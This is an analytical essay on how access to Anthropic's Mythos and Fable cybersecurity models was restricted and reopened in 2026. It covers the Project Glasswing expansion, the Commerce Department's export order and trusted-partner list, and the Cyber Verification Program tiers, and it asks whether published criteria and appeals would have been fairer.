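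Anthropic announced a larger expansion on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and existing members. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had software that an attacker could exploit with catastrophic results, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

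That standard favours large organisations, but it also protects some small ones. Many of the new members supply software to others, so a clinic may benefit when its supplier repairs a flaw. The clinic would still need the model, or a security firm with access to it, to find mistakes in its own network setup.

By then the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. On that estimate, the 200 or so members and invitees were at most about one in a thousand of those who would need them.

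No EU agency had access to Mythos that spring. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first to get it. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. But according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official said the agency could not yet use the model because the EU still had to set up a secure way to do so.

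### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to general customers and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing members. It charged the same price for both, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from both models reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. It could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it shut out Americans too. Its other models kept running, presumably including Mythos Preview for members who still used it.

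The stated concern was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had reported the weakness.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this risk as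 his reason.

Mayer Brown's lawyers called the order novel because the department had apparently never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned entry ECCN 4E091 had covered only weights. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name that item.

The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner.

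Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires. They also asked what evidence and criteria it had used, and who could decide to restore access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order before the end of the month, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

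### The trusted-partner list and GPT-5.6

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

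The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, among them many of the largest American firms, according to a Reuters source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, but the government does not appear to have published criteria for the list or a way to apply.

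Access to Mythos 5 now depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A French engineer at an approved American bank could use it, but an American engineer at an unlisted start-up could not, because Anthropic offered it only to those on the list. After two weeks, the government had in effect stopped using nationality as its main test.

For the next few days, Mythos 5 was available with its looser safeguards, while Fable 5, which had stronger ones, remained unavailable to everyone. This was probably because Mythos 5 went to a short list of vetted organisations, whereas anyone could have bought Fable 5.

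OpenAI limited its own release that same week. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request before an American model came out. OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users.

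GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. A White House official told Axios for *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the company had never needed permission. This matches the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing the government's request would be risky, because it came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

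### The return of Fable and the slower return of Mythos

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Customers still lost some use of the model under the settlement. Anthropic had trained a new filter to deal with the weakness, and it warned that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the American government about access for Glasswing's international members. The EU was negotiating with Washington too, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

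ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay partly to arguments over the type and scope of access and partly to the American restrictions. By September Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

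Meanwhile, Anthropic was finding ways to sell Mythos's capabilities without selling direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service, introduced on 21 August, that lets business customers scan their own code with the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way.

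This reaches far more defenders than an invitation-only group does. It also gives security companies with direct access something valuable to sell to organisations that lack such access.

### Applying for access since October

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members to the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

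| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins and confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

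An individual applying for Defense Access must prove their identity with a government document and describe their security work. A security testing company applying for Red Team Access must supply evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller company without any of these can still qualify if it registered at least a year ago, advertises its testing services, has two certified testers and can document recent work.

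Small companies can qualify under these rules, though established companies can probably do so more easily than new ones. A start-up registered six months ago would need to earn an accreditation, or find a flaw and get public credit for it. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the American government, so the government still influences who gets the fewest restrictions.

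The arrangement continued with November's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a separate programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

### How long different users waited

General customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days, until the government withdrew its order, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Legion's Canadian teams lost a tool the company said it relied on, though nobody had accused them of misusing it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect customers' nationality, presumably so it could obey a similar order without cutting off all its customers.

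Small security firms waited much longer than this for Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and opened applications for direct use of a Mythos model six months later, on 6 October. Anyone could download the comparable Chinese model GLM-5.3 from mid-September. A criminal could therefore get abilities like those of Mythos Preview about three weeks before an independent security researcher could apply to Anthropic for them.

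The researcher could have downloaded GLM-5.3 too, and vetted security teams already had looser safeguards on some of Anthropic's weaker models. But the restriction was supposed to give defenders a head start, and defenders without an invitation or a suitable business account got little direct benefit from it. They may have benefited indirectly because large firms with early access found extra flaws in widely used products.

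The early members gained the most. They had months to check their software before attackers could download anything similar, and some of them sell security products. The government also gained, because it kept its own access and Anthropic promised officials early use of new models and computing power to test them.

### The government's defence and its critics

One official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another blamed the company's response to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after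 a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic's side disputes this account. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic never refused to resolve the problem. In a Reuters report carried by teiss, a person close to the company says the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Outsiders cannot tell who behaved worse that Friday, but the order suited the problem poorly if the concern was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. An order to repair or withdraw Fable 5 would have dealt with that weakness. A ban on foreign users, had Anthropic been able to apply it, would still have let American criminals exploit it. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organisations.

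According to a source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials thought a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would better explain the order restricting it. If so, the government had a serious reason to act quickly, but cutting off the suspected customer would have been more precise than cutting off every foreigner.

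The weakness also probably did not make Fable 5 more dangerous than its competitors. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including an open-weight Chinese one, and found that they could produce the same results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Bracy describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts agreed that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and said that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

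European critics were more worried about dependence on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had all lost a model they were trying out. An essay published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, counters that Americans lost the models too, and that the order was probably a safety measure that used the wrong legal tool. That seems right about the motive, but losing access is just as disruptive for a British hospital whether or not the order was hostile.

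OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted part of the government's case. SmarterX quotes him as saying that a compulsory preview period for safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI picks the customers for its own security models, so he objects to who does the picking. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. Both companies would rather keep choosing customers themselves, but they are right that if the government draws up its list in private, everyone else has little idea how to qualify.

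### Money, connections and skill

Roth observes that contested markets tend to move abroad, which suggests that when a ban can be evaded, it restricts the poorest people most. A couple from a country that bans surrogacy can travel to one that allows it only if they can afford to.

What happened in 2026 only partly fits this. Large firms dominated the first group in April, and many also appeared on the June list. But the model's price probably did not keep small organisations out. If checking a hospital's software takes 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, it would have cost $3,750 with Mythos Preview and would cost $1,200 with Mythos 5.2. Many small hospitals could afford either sum, but they were not invited in April.

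Being American, or well known to Anthropic or the White House, mattered more for access than having money. The June order cut off JPMorganChase from Fable 5 at the same moment as hobbyists with $20 subscriptions. In September, ENISA and the British institute, both well-funded public bodies, had less access than some private American firms.

The leaks also worked differently from surrogacy abroad. A foreign substitute for Mythos Preview cost nothing to download, so a small company could get it as easily as a bank. To use it well, the company needed suitable machines and someone who could run a large model and interpret the results. Skilled criminals could manage that, and a three-person firm of security specialists probably could too, but a water company with one technician probably couldn't.

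So the restrictions seem to have fallen hardest on organisations with few connections and few specialists. Many of these are also short of money, so Roth's claim is roughly right about who loses access but less accurate about why. Testing this properly would require complete lists of the organisations granted and refused access, which neither Anthropic nor the government has published.

### What published criteria and appeals would have changed

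Published criteria would have made the most difference in April. If Anthropic had announced then that it would admit organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people, the power and water companies it invited in June could have applied two months earlier. Small organisations would still not have qualified, but they would have known to ask their software suppliers to apply.

Criteria would also have made it harder to reject about 70 companies for lack of computing capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic could provide 1,000 units of use a month, that the government needed 200 and that each of 50 members used 12. Another 70 companies using 12 units each would have needed 840, but only 200 were left. Anthropic could instead have reserved 200 units for the government and limited all 120 organisations to about 6.7 units each. Existing members would have found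 fewer flaws, but the newcomers would probably have more than made up for it, because the first searches of unchecked software tend to find the easiest flaws.

No appeal could have helped in the 90 minutes Anthropic had on 12 June. A better law might have let the government suspend a model immediately, but only for seven days unless it proved its case to a judge. Fable 5 might then have returned around 19 June instead of 1 July. If the government had shown the judge good evidence that a Chinese group was using Mythos 5, that model could have stayed suspended while Fable 5 returned.

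The judge would also have needed a standard for how serious a weakness has to be. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting one. It would score a weakness partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. On Anthropic's evidence, the weakness in Fable 5 would have scored low. A government has reason to be wary of a standard written by the companies it would apply to, but it could write its own along similar lines.

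An application process for the list of 26 June would have let an unlisted American utility ask for a place and a foreign Glasswing member ask why it had lost one. Criteria alone would have helped ENISA less, because the EU had to arrange secure access and agree on its scope with Anthropic, and Washington could still have refused. A deadline for each decision would at least have shown whether the EU, Anthropic or Washington was causing the delay.

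The October rules supply criteria and, for two of the three tiers, target times. They let a rejected applicant try again after seven days but describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot a document but does little for one that Anthropic has misjudged, which needs somebody else to look at the case, perhaps the independent body that Anthropic suggested in April. Impostors can learn from published criteria which documents to forge, so it makes sense to keep some checks secret, as long as honest applicants learn why they were refused.
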